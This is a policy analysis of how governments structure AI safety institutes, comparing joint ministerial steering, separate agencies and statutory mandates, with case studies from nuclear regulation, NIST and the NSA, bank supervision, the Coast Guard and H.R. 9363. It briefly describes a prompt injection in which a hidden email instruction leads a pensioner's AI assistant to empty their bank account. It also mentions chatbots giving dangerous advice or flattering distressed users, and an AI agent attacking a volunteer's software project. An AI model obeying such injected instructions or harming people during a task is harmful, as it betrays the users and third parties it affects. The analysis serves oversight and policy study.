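A vote on a steering body gives a ministry little influence if it cannot pay for the work it wants. Suppose a security ministry offers an institute £8 million for hacking tests and a consumer ministry offers £2 million for studies of users. Each has one vote and both approve the plan, but the institute still does four times as much security work as user research. The consumer ministry cannot object without risking its own £2 million. A common fund would help, as long as neither ministry could withdraw its share after losing an argument.

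The same imbalance exists in Washington. Michael works for the Pentagon and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, while Ferguson has had to ask Congress for investigators and a secure computer system. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America complained that the administration had cut and hampered consumer protection agencies, and called for more money for them at the federal and state levels.

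Members can also avoid conflict by dividing the work. Kupor has suggested that the Force may recommend that different federal agencies each regulate part of AI. That might be sensible, but it would end joint steering, because the security agencies would no longer need the FTC's agreement. The charter also allows the government to transfer the Force's functions to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. If that agency were an intelligence or defence body, the consumer seat could disappear along with the Force.

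On 13 October, the Justice Department established a second coordinating body, its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes both the fraud and national security divisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force is the department's main contact with Clayton's group and recommends which cases prosecutors should put first. Fraud victims gain another advocate, but a decision about them may now pass through two committees before anyone acts.

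Responsibility becomes harder to trace as membership grows. If a company reports that its chatbot has been giving users dangerous medical advice and nobody warns the public, Michael can say he only runs the reporting system, Ferguson can say he never received the report, and Clayton can say he coordinates agencies but does not direct them. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but objected that nobody yet knew what authority the role had, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. France and Japan can reduce this problem more easily because a permanent institute can name one official who answers for each kind of work.

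### The case for negotiation

Defenders of joint steering can accept all of this and still prefer it to control by one ministry, because a minister who wants to drop a subject has to tell the other members, give reasons and perhaps offer something in return. That takes time, and researchers, companies and legislators may find out in the meantime. In France, for instance, the defence secretariat could not easily end reliability testing without the enterprise directorate noticing. LNE, which does the testing, would notice too.

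The delay is a drawback when an institute needs to respond quickly. Canada's minister could ask his institute to look into OpenAI within weeks of a mass shooting, when a council of ten ministries might still have been discussing the terms of reference. Slow decisions also keep the existing balance between an institute's purposes in place, even when that balance is bad.

American experience only partly supports the argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight of AI, while Michael, like David Sacks, is wary of it. Such disputes have changed policy. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an earlier draft of the June order allowed 90 days to review a model instead of 30. However, the public learned about this bargaining mainly from journalists, and the White House released few details about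 the Force when setting it up.

Ministries can see how they negotiate with one another, but others may not. A steering body could fix much of this by publishing its work plan, each member's contribution and any formal objections, with sensitive technical details removed. A consumer agency that lost a vote could then at least tell the public what it had asked for.

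## Giving each purpose its own agency

A government can give security testing and public-safety work separate agencies, each with its own head, budget and legal duties. Under joint steering, several ministries must agree on how to run one institute that does both. With separate agencies, nobody has to win a vote to keep public-safety work going, and the two kinds of work no longer compete for the same staff.

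The agencies still depend on the same small group of specialists and on access to the same developers. Some harms also fall outside every agency's mandate. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and a pensioner's AI assistant follows it and empties the pensioner's bank account. The security institute could correctly treat this as consumer fraud, the consumer regulator as computer crime, and the bank's supervisor as a valid order to the bank.

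American nuclear power, American computer standards and banking all have longer records of separation than AI does.

### Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and public safety

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three functions: making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) argue in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these functions were in many ways inseparable but proved incompatible within one agency. The AEC put weapons and promotion first. Members of Congress pressed it to show progress and threatened to make it build reactors itself if private companies were too slow.

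This affected safety decisions as early as 1956. In January of that year, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction three to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. They refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan.

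The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC then considered splitting it. The committee's staff advised against this, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the panel's reports public and required hearings on every reactor. According to Offenhauer's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2009), the AEC put its regulators under their own director in 1961, but the director still reported to the same commissioners.

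This internal separation did not protect the money for safety research. The AEC diverted funds from research on existing reactor designs to the fast breeder, over the objections of its regulatory staff. Then, in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a 9-inch-long model of a reactor core. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. A real core is 144 inches long, so the test could not settle whether real plants were safe. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from its congressional committee, partly because it was seeking political support for the breeder.

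On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and the two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Safety was only one motive for the split. After the oil embargo, President Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly because he hoped it would license nuclear plants faster.

| Function | Before the split | After the split | Outside safety check |
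|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of civilian reactors | AEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The NRC, which licenses them |
| Promotion of nuclear power | AEC | Energy research agency, then the Department of Energy from 1977 | Not applicable |
| Weapons production | AEC | Energy research agency, then the Department of Energy from 1977 | None until 1988, then an advisory board |

The split gave the NRC the final say on the safety of civilian plants. Officials responsible for promoting nuclear power could no longer overrule it or spend its research money.

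But it did not immediately change how regulators thought. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wrote in its overview, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, for example in its reluctance to apply new safety standards to older plants. A serving NRC commissioner told the President's Commission that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, and Wilson's account of agency culture would predict that old habits came with it.

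The split also left weapons plants much as they were. They did not need the licences that brought published standards, public hearings and lawsuits to commercial reactors. Offenhauer describes contractors at the plants treating safety orders as goals to reach over time. The government rarely punished them because it depended on them for weapons. By 1990, repairing the resulting safety and environmental damage and replacing ageing facilities could have cost as much as $155 billion, according to GAO's *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1990).

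Congress created an outside safety board for these plants in 1988 but gave it no power to enforce its advice, because some policymakers feared that a full regulator would delay weapons production. The energy secretary must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. Secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades, so advice can have influence without a veto. However, HSToday reported that a congressional audit found a department order had restricted the board's access to information in ways the law did not. The department replaced the order in June 2020.

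The nuclear split supports removing industrial promotion from an AI testing body more strongly than it supports separating security evaluation from public-safety work. The American institute's competitiveness duties resemble the AEC's promotional role. The weapons plants are a warning about the security side of any split, because the most secret work kept the weakest outside checks. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found that the Department of Energy still regulated the safety of more than 200 high-hazard nuclear facilities that its own contractors ran.

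### Civilian computer standards and the NSA

Congress also tried to separate civilian computer security from intelligence work. According to an internal NSA memo quoted on EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* page, the agency "engineered" a 1984 presidential directive that made the NSA director responsible for the security of all American government information systems. The directive took this role from the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST.

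Congress reversed this in the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law in January 1988. The act gave NIST the job of writing standards for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. NIST had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only where it judged them suitable. The president could reject a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress when using it.

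In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that partly undid this arrangement. A working group with three members from each agency would review NIST's planned security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could then go to the president. NIST could not proceed in the meantime, so the NSA could delay a standard without the president formally rejecting it, and Congress might therefore not find out.

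Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, testified for the congressional audit office that a clause in the agreement between the two agencies appeared to give the NSA more than the advisory role Congress intended. NIST said the clause covered only new research projects. Socolar replied that the NSA could still delay research that NIST considered justified.

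#### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

The most serious known failure of NIST's independence involved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software uses such generators to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can usually read the messages.

The generator used two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where mathematicians can add points together and multiply them by whole numbers. It also kept a secret number, *s*. Writing x(...) for the first coordinate of a point, each round worked roughly like this:

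1. Replace *s* with x(*s·P*).
2. Calculate x(*s·Q*) with the new *s*, remove 16 bits and output the rest.

An outsider who sees the output cannot feasibly work out *s*. But whoever chose the points could have picked them so that *P = d·Q* for some number *d* that only they know. They could then try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits to recover the point *s·Q*, and multiply it by *d* to get *s·P*. The first coordinate of *s·P* is the generator's next secret number, which would let them predict everything the generator then produces.

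Researchers also found that the output was not quite random. Removing more bits would have fixed this and also left the holder of *d* with too many possibilities to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed.

#### Why NIST approved it

The NSA had supplied both the algorithm and the points. Members of the standards group learned of the possible trapdoor in 2005, but NIST still published the algorithm the next year. The standard included a method for generating different points, but products had to include the NSA's points to pass NIST's validation programme. More than 50 validated modules implemented the algorithm, though not all of them necessarily used it.

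In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm. It then asked its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, for a review. The committee recruited seven experts, and its report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes their individual assessments.

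One of the reviewers, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it highly likely that the NSA had built a trapdoor into the algorithm. He found that NIST had believed in good faith that there was no trapdoor, but had "deferred extensively to NSA". NIST told the reviewers that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. NIST's own staff had concentrated on other designs, which were closer to their expertise. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST was probably too hard on itself, but agreed that it needed enough mathematicians to judge an algorithm without depending on the NSA.

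The reviewers did not want NIST to stop consulting the NSA, whose advice had improved earlier standards. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more specialists, make sure it could reject the NSA's advice, and seek changes to any requirement to consult the NSA that limited its independence. In response, NIST put another $6 million into cryptography-related work and promised to publish the NSA's comments on draft standards unless the law prevented it (NIST, 2015). It was also revising its agreement with the NSA and had removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft standard.

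The 1987 act gave NIST the authority to refuse advice, but NIST lacked the expertise to use that authority well. A consumer regulator that relies on a security institute to test chatbots would have the same problem. The institute might also have reasons to keep a weakness secret, especially if it works closely with intelligence agencies. This conflict already exists in the United States, where the NSA now decides which AI models need a security review.

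### Banks and their customers

Bank supervisors have often had to both keep banks solvent and make them treat customers fairly. These goals can conflict, because a loan on unfair terms may be profitable for the bank, at least until borrowers stop paying.

The clearest American evidence of neglect comes from mortgage regulation. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to ban unfair practices by all mortgage lenders, including those it did not supervise. The Federal Reserve did not issue broad rules against risky lending until July 2008, after the market for high-risk mortgages had collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then moved most consumer protection in finance to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But the combined mandate may not have been the main cause of the delay, because several of the Federal Reserve's leaders believed that markets would discipline lenders, and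 a separate agency run by people with that view might also have waited.

Britain's experience was more mixed. Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority did both jobs. While it was in charge, banks sold loan insurance to millions of people who did not need it or could not claim on it, and the banks later paid back about £38 billion. The authority's own 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland found that it had also given too little attention to the bank's capital and cash. In April 2013 the government gave solvency to the Prudential Regulation Authority and the treatment of customers to the Financial Conduct Authority.

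Bank stability still had priority after both splits. In Britain, the solvency regulator can stop the conduct regulator from acting in ways that would threaten financial stability. In the United States, a council of regulators can set aside one of the consumer bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote if the rule endangers the banking system. Neither consumer agency can block a stability decision on the grounds that it would hurt customers.

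A single-purpose agency is also an easy political target. A president who opposes consumer regulation can attack a consumer bureau while leaving bank supervision intact. Congress had tried to protect the American bureau by funding it through the Federal Reserve and limiting the president's power to dismiss its director. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told staff to stop nearly all work, and that July Congress cut its funding cap by almost half. The NRC has faced political pressure too. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) traces that pressure from a "near-death experience" in the 1990s to an executive order by President Trump.

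The advantage of a separate agency is that people notice when its work stops. An order to stop work at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made national news, whereas the Federal Reserve drew much less attention when it left its mortgage powers largely unused for years.

### How Europe divides AI work

The European Union has written both purposes into one law, the AI Act of 2024. The act defines the "systemic risk" of the most capable models to include serious effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers.

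Unlike the British and American institutes, the AI Office has legal powers behind it. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to its source code. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines.

The act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which remain a matter for national governments. This exclusion depends on a system's use, so the AI Office can still examine whether a commercial model would help a terrorist. Developers can show compliance by following a 2025 code of practice, which covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But the AI Office has no intelligence service, so it relies on national governments for any secret knowledge that a weapons test requires.

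Responsibility for consumer products is split further. National authorities supervise most AI products, but the AI Office supervises a product when the same company built both it and the underlying model. The AI Office could therefore handle a case in which ChatGPT harmed a teenager, while a national regulator could handle one involving a companion app that runs on another company's model. The AI Office also supports European AI companies and research, which is the kind of promotional role that the NRC's founders tried to separate from regulation.

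### Consumer regulators in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive products, including chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. State attorneys general can demand records and sue under their own consumer laws. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children.

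Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, enforces a narrower law, the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for search engines and for services where users see each other's posts. In November 2024 Ofcom said the act covered some chatbots, such as those that search several websites or let users share chatbots they have made. A chatbot that only holds private conversations could fall outside it. In February 2026 ministers promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would apply to encouraging suicide, which is illegal, but usually not to flattery that slowly makes a distressed user worse.

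The British data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has handled cases that a security institute would probably not take up. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks its My AI chatbot posed to children's privacy. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The regulator got this result without testing an unreleased model, although a better assessment does not prove that the chatbot became safer.

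### Do other agencies make a narrow institute harmless?

Defenders of a narrow institute can argue that it does no harm to leave out some risks if another agency handles them. Peter Kyle made a version of this argument when he excluded bias from AISI's work. It depends on what the other agencies can actually do:

| Body | Can demand company records | Tests models before release | Main gap for a distressed teenager |
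|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | It cannot order changes to a product |
| American institute | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | The harm is outside its written duties |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Not routinely, but it can evaluate models | It may not supervise the app |
| FTC | Yes | No | It usually acts after a product is on sale |
| Ofcom | Yes, from services its law covers | No | Its law was not written for private chatbots |

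Early access to a model matters less for protecting this teenager than for protecting a power grid, and the company's complaints and safety records may be more useful than an unreleased model. The FTC can demand those records, something the Canadian institute could not do after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. For harm that has already happened, a regulator with few engineers may therefore achieve more than an expert institute without legal powers.

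Technical staff matter more. If a company tells the FTC that its chatbot responded safely in 98% of test conversations about self-harm, someone at the FTC has to ask how long the conversations lasted, whether the company tested the version on sale and who graded the answers. A test of single questions could miss a chatbot that becomes dangerous after three weeks of nightly conversation. Without staff who can spot this flaw, the FTC would rely on the company's judgement much as NIST relied on the NSA's.

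An institute could lend its testers or software to the regulators. This would be cheaper than building several laboratories and would ease the shortage of specialists that worried Congress's staff in 1956. But if the institute's superiors care only about security, a request for tests concerning teenagers could wait until after every new hacking test. Regulators would still need a few specialists of their own to design the questions and check the answers.

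Kyle's argument is partly right about bias, because another British agency was already doing work on hiring software that AISI was not. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office published audits of AI recruitment tools and made nearly 300 recommendations to their suppliers. It found that some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. But the audits covered specialist products from companies that agreed to take part, not the general-purpose models that employers can also use to sort applications. AISI has early access to many of those models but has been told not to look for bias in them.

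## Protecting both purposes by law inside one agency

A government can also keep both kinds of work in one institute and pass a law that stops the institute's superiors from dropping either. This keeps scarce specialists together, and it doesn't depend on several ministries continuing to agree. Congress took this approach in 2002, when it moved the US Coast Guard into the new Department of Homeland Security. Auditors then tracked how many hours the Coast Guard's ships, boats and aircraft spent on each mission, which makes this the best-measured case of a legally protected duty.

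### What section 888 forbids

Before September 2001 the Coast Guard spent most of its time rescuing sailors, maintaining buoys, policing fisheries and chasing drug smugglers. Section 888 of the Homeland Security Act lists 11 Coast Guard missions and classes five as homeland security: port security, drug interdiction, migrant interdiction, defence readiness and other law enforcement, which is mainly keeping out foreign fishing boats. The other six are marine safety, search and rescue, navigation aids, fisheries protection, pollution control and ice operations.

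The section has four main protections:

- The secretary of homeland security may not "substantially or significantly" reduce any of the missions, or the Coast Guard's ability to perform them, unless Congress passes another law.
- The secretary can suspend that ban for up to 90 days, but must certify to Congress that there is a clear, compelling and immediate need.
- The department may not hand Coast Guard ships or aircraft to its other branches for their main and continuing use.
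- The department's inspector general must review the performance of every mission each year, with particular emphasis on the six that are not security missions.

The ban covers all 11 missions, according to a summary by the inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2012). But the section doesn't define "significantly" or set a minimum number of hours, patrols or people. The inspector general can report a decline but can't reverse it.

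### Coast Guard hours before and after

GAO's *Relationship between Resources Used and Results Achieved Needs to Be Clearer* (2004) compares fiscal year 2003 with a yearly average for the two years before the attacks.

| Mission | Class in the act | Hours before the attacks | Hours in 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port security | Security | 19,291 | 254,640 | +1,220% |
| Defence readiness | Security | 6,446 | 39,853 | +518% |
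| Migrant interdiction | Security | 29,642 | 53,559 | +81% |
| Drug interdiction | Security | 122,694 | 69,268 | −44% |
| Foreign fishing boats | Security | 7,953 | 6,712 | −16% |
| Search and rescue | Other | 82,689 | 64,383 | −22% |
| Fisheries protection | Other | 91,255 | 67,576 | −26% |
| Navigation aids | Other | 112,148 | 110,456 | −2% |
| Ice operations | Other | 11,935 | 17,217 | +44% |

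Total hours rose by 39%, to about 741,000, because the Coast Guard had more boats and its budget grew by 32% after inflation between 2001 and 2003. Even so, the six non-security missions together lost about 9% of their hours. The Coast Guard joined the department only in March 2003, so part of this decline came before the clause could have had much effect.

Drug interdiction lost the most hours of any mission in the table, more than search and rescue and fisheries protection combined. GAO had earlier counted it as a non-security mission, but the act classified it as a security mission. A reader who compared only the security and non-security totals would therefore have missed this loss.

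Results did not clearly worsen when hours fell. The Coast Guard saved 87.7% of mariners in distress in 2003, up from 84.2% in 2001. Officials said that they had received fewer distress calls, that safety classes had prevented some accidents, and that boats on security patrol were sometimes closer to people in trouble. The share of fishermen who followed the rules fell only from 98.6% to 97.1%. But the Coast Guard had little data to explain why results held up, and GAO advised caution because some measures were weak.

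The figures also leave out much of the work. The Coast Guard had no system for recording staff time, so GAO could count only the hours of ships, boats and aircraft. Most marine safety and pollution work, such as inspecting ships in port, does not use the agency's own vessels or aircraft. Auditors would face the same problem at an AI institute if they tracked computing time, because hacking tests use a lot of it and interviews with distressed users use almost none.

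### Was there a recovery?

The security missions' lead over the others narrowed in fiscal year 2008, according to Marine Link's *DHS Review of USCG Mission Performance* (2009). It then widened again, from 10% of hours to 12% in 2009, as Defense Daily's *IG* reported. Chuck Hill's CG Blog's *Giving More than 100%* relays the official shares by mission for what appears to be the same year, since they produce the same 12-point gap. Combined with GAO's figures, they show where the time went:

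| Share of all hours | Before the attacks | 2003 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port security | 4% | 34% | 25% |
| Drug and migrant interdiction | 29% | 17% | 22% |
| Defence readiness | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Search and rescue | 15% | 9% | 8% |
| All five security missions | 35% | 57% | 56% |

Time spent on port security fell after 2003, which fits the idea that alarm about terrorism was fading. But most of that time went to other security missions. Search and rescue did not regain its earlier share, though that share depends on how many people call for help.

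The non-security missions may still have recovered in total hours. They made up 44% of all hours in 2009, so they would have been back at their old level if the Coast Guard was running about 788,000 hours a year. That is possible, since total hours kept rising until 2005 and then fell by less than 1% in 2006 (DHS OIG, 2008). If they did recover, new money explains it, because a smaller share of a larger fleet's time can amount to the same number of hours.

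The effect of the ban itself is harder to find. The DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) reported "a clear trend toward emphasizing the homeland security missions" in its *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2007)* (2008), and expected the other missions to keep having difficulty meeting their targets. The Coast Guard objected to the use of its budget figures to project future spending. By fiscal year 2011, the forecast looked too pessimistic. The Coast Guard met 9 of 12 targets for its non-security missions that year and only 5 of 11 for its security missions, and it budgeted almost equally for the two groups, according to DHS OIG (2012), which made no recommendations.

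A more recent case suggests that the ban still leaves commanders wide freedom to move resources between missions. In August 2022 the Coast Guard began a surge operation against migration by sea from Cuba and Haiti, which was still running in November 2025. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Maritime Interdictions* (2026) found that the Coast Guard redirected ships and aircraft from other missions, including drug interdiction, which reduced its ability to carry out those missions. The Coast Guard missed its main drug interdiction target every year from 2015 to 2024, despite lowering the target three times, but old ships and staff shortages also contributed.

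The ban may have stopped a secretary from abolishing a mission or giving its ships away, though nobody can observe the cuts a secretary decided not to propose. It did not stop staff from shifting effort, and the money probably did more than the ban to limit the damage. The yearly review gave Congress public figures to question, but DHS OIG's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard’s Mission Performance (FY 2010)* (2011) acknowledges that the inspector general's office did not verify the hours it took from the Coast Guard.

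### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

The American AI institute has no such law, so the commerce secretary was able to rewrite its mandate in 2025. On 18 June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four co-sponsors introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would give the institute a statutory basis. Obernolte's main argument was continuity; he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to set up a brand-new agency (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*).

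The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went through committee, would require the Commerce Department to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. A secretary could then no longer close the center by announcement alone, though the bill would let the secretary study whether to move it elsewhere in the department.

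The first of the center's three general activities is to measure AI risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The word "including" allows the center to study other risks but does not require it to. The other activities are sharing information about risks between the government and outsiders, and supporting American leadership in AI.

The specific duties lean further towards security. The director must improve defences against seven threats, including jailbreaks, tampering with models and hidden instructions that hijack an AI system. The director must also offer developers voluntary testing agreements covering risks to national or economic security, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A separate duty to support work on standards covers reliability as well as security, which could help ordinary users.

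Most of these duties apply to "covered" AI systems. Officials would have 180 days to define that term by identifying systems "with national or economic security implications". The White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the head of the cybersecurity agency would help write the definition. A companion chatbot that is poor at hacking might fall outside it, even if many teenagers use the chatbot.

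This limit was added late. The draft of 16 June, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), left the definition to NIST and the institute and did not tie it to security. That draft would also have required the institute to publish its standards and guidelines. In the substitute, dated six days later, the institute only supports NIST's laboratories in developing them.

A director who wanted to study the chatbot could still do so. One clause allows the center to evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system, as determined by the Director". Another allows any further action needed to measure AI risks. A broad reading of "economic security" could also cover large-scale fraud. So the bill permits public-safety work but does not require it.

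The consultation clause would make neglect more likely. The director must consult the White House science office, the departments of energy, defence and homeland security, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency the director considers relevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is not named, so it would be consulted only if the director considered it relevant. The director must also try to consult private organisations, including small businesses, academics and non-profits.

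The director "may" release an evaluation but doesn't have to, and anything released should go through NIST's usual internal review. Information from developers would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The center could publish it only with the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

If a developer gave the center records showing that its chatbot handles talk of self-harm worse after three weeks of conversation, the center could not publish them without consent, and the FTC could not rely on the center's copy to regulate the chatbot. The FTC could probably still demand the originals from the company, if it knew to ask. The clause has a sensible purpose, since companies that cooperate voluntarily will share less if regulators can use what they share against them. But it fits poorly with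 Obernolte's hope that the institute would create a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries, because those agencies could use the institute's methods but not the evidence developers gave it.

One clause would give the director the right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would help with a problem the institute had in 2026, when the White House gave key decisions to the NSA. The clause would protect the institute's influence but give public-safety work no advocate of its own.

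The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The center could hire at most 15 experts at special rates of pay. The whole section would expire five years after becoming law.

### What happened in committee

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing the limit on expert hires. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the funding.

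Valerie Foushee, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed the most relevant amendment, which would have added child-safety assessments, but she withdrew it. The House Science Committee says it accepted her amendment on research into how AI systems reach their answers, as well as others on standards for AI agents and on AI that conducts AI research. The office of Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had struck down or barred several Democratic priorities, including some on young people's exposure to AI.

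The same day, the committee also approved a bill for NIST to support technology that helps consumers recognise AI-made content, and another for a voluntary national database of AI safety and security flaws. Both bills give the work to NIST as a whole, so public-safety work could grow there without becoming a duty of the institute that tests unreleased models.

None of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill for a vote in December. In late November he still wanted to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. If H.R. 9363 has not become law by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

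Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which might help an amendment on child safety. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes an uphill battle, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that could hold back the industry.

### Other American bills and South Korea's law

H.R. 9363 grew out of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. That draft would authorise $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The institute would write voluntary guidelines and evaluate AI systems, while large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government. Obernolte and Trahan then split the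 draft into separate bills and put the incident-reporting requirement in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

By December Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan may have to advance the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarised them.

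A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

South Korea has already written its institute into law through the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. The act allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to maintain trust in AI. The institute's tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and working with other countries.

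| Law or proposal | Body | Harm it is aimed at | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Institute in NIST, for five years | National and economic security | None, testing is voluntary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Same institute, with $100 million a year | Mainly AI security | None for the institute, but large developers must report incidents |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Access before release, and recommendations that can delay it |
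| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Regulator in Commerce | Severe risks from the largest models | Outside audits, incident reports, power to block models |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in Commerce | Dangerous advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Regulator in Commerce | Dangerous models, unintended harm to third parties | Evaluators inside companies, legal liability |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Institute that the science minister may run | Risks to life, body and property | None in the article on the institute |

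The Korean law's statement of purpose starts with harm to people, so it protects public-safety work better than H.R. 9363 in that respect. A minister could not easily argue that harm to a distressed teenager was outside the institute's scope. But the law only permits the minister to run an institute and the government to fund it. H.R. 9363 would secure the institute's existence for five years but leave most work on harm to users optional.

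The three frontier proposals would give the institute powers it lacks, but more power over developers wouldn't necessarily mean more attention to ordinary users. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which comes closest to protecting them, would make developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as an agent's attack on a volunteer's software project. A user who gets worse after months of conversation is not a third party in the same sense. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the revised FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand, which might help that user indirectly.

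### Six legal tools

When a law protects a duty, superiors can't quietly drop it. Section 888 of the Homeland Security Act and FEMA's 2006 reform act both protect duties this way. The Coast Guard's experience suggests that the law should also set a numerical threshold. For example, it could require the institute to notify Congress 60 days before cutting the staff hours for either purpose by more than 10% in a year. Officials could still make the cut, but they would have to explain it first.

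A separate budget line reserves money for one purpose, to prevent diversions like the Atomic Energy Commission's. If Congress reserved a quarter of H.R. 9363's $20 million for public-safety work, the resulting $5 million a year would be enough for a small team and some long studies. A fixed minimum gives more protection than a percentage, which yields less money when the whole budget is cut.

When the two purposes share staff, reserving effort for public safety reduces security work. In the two-task model, with k at 0.5 and a security reward of 1.5, public-safety effort fell to 0.33. If a law kept it at 0.67, security effort would be 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.67, or about 1.17, instead of 1.33. The law would therefore double public-safety work and reduce security work by an eighth. Legislators should at least know that they are making this trade, and whether it is a good one depends on how much each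 kind of work is worth.

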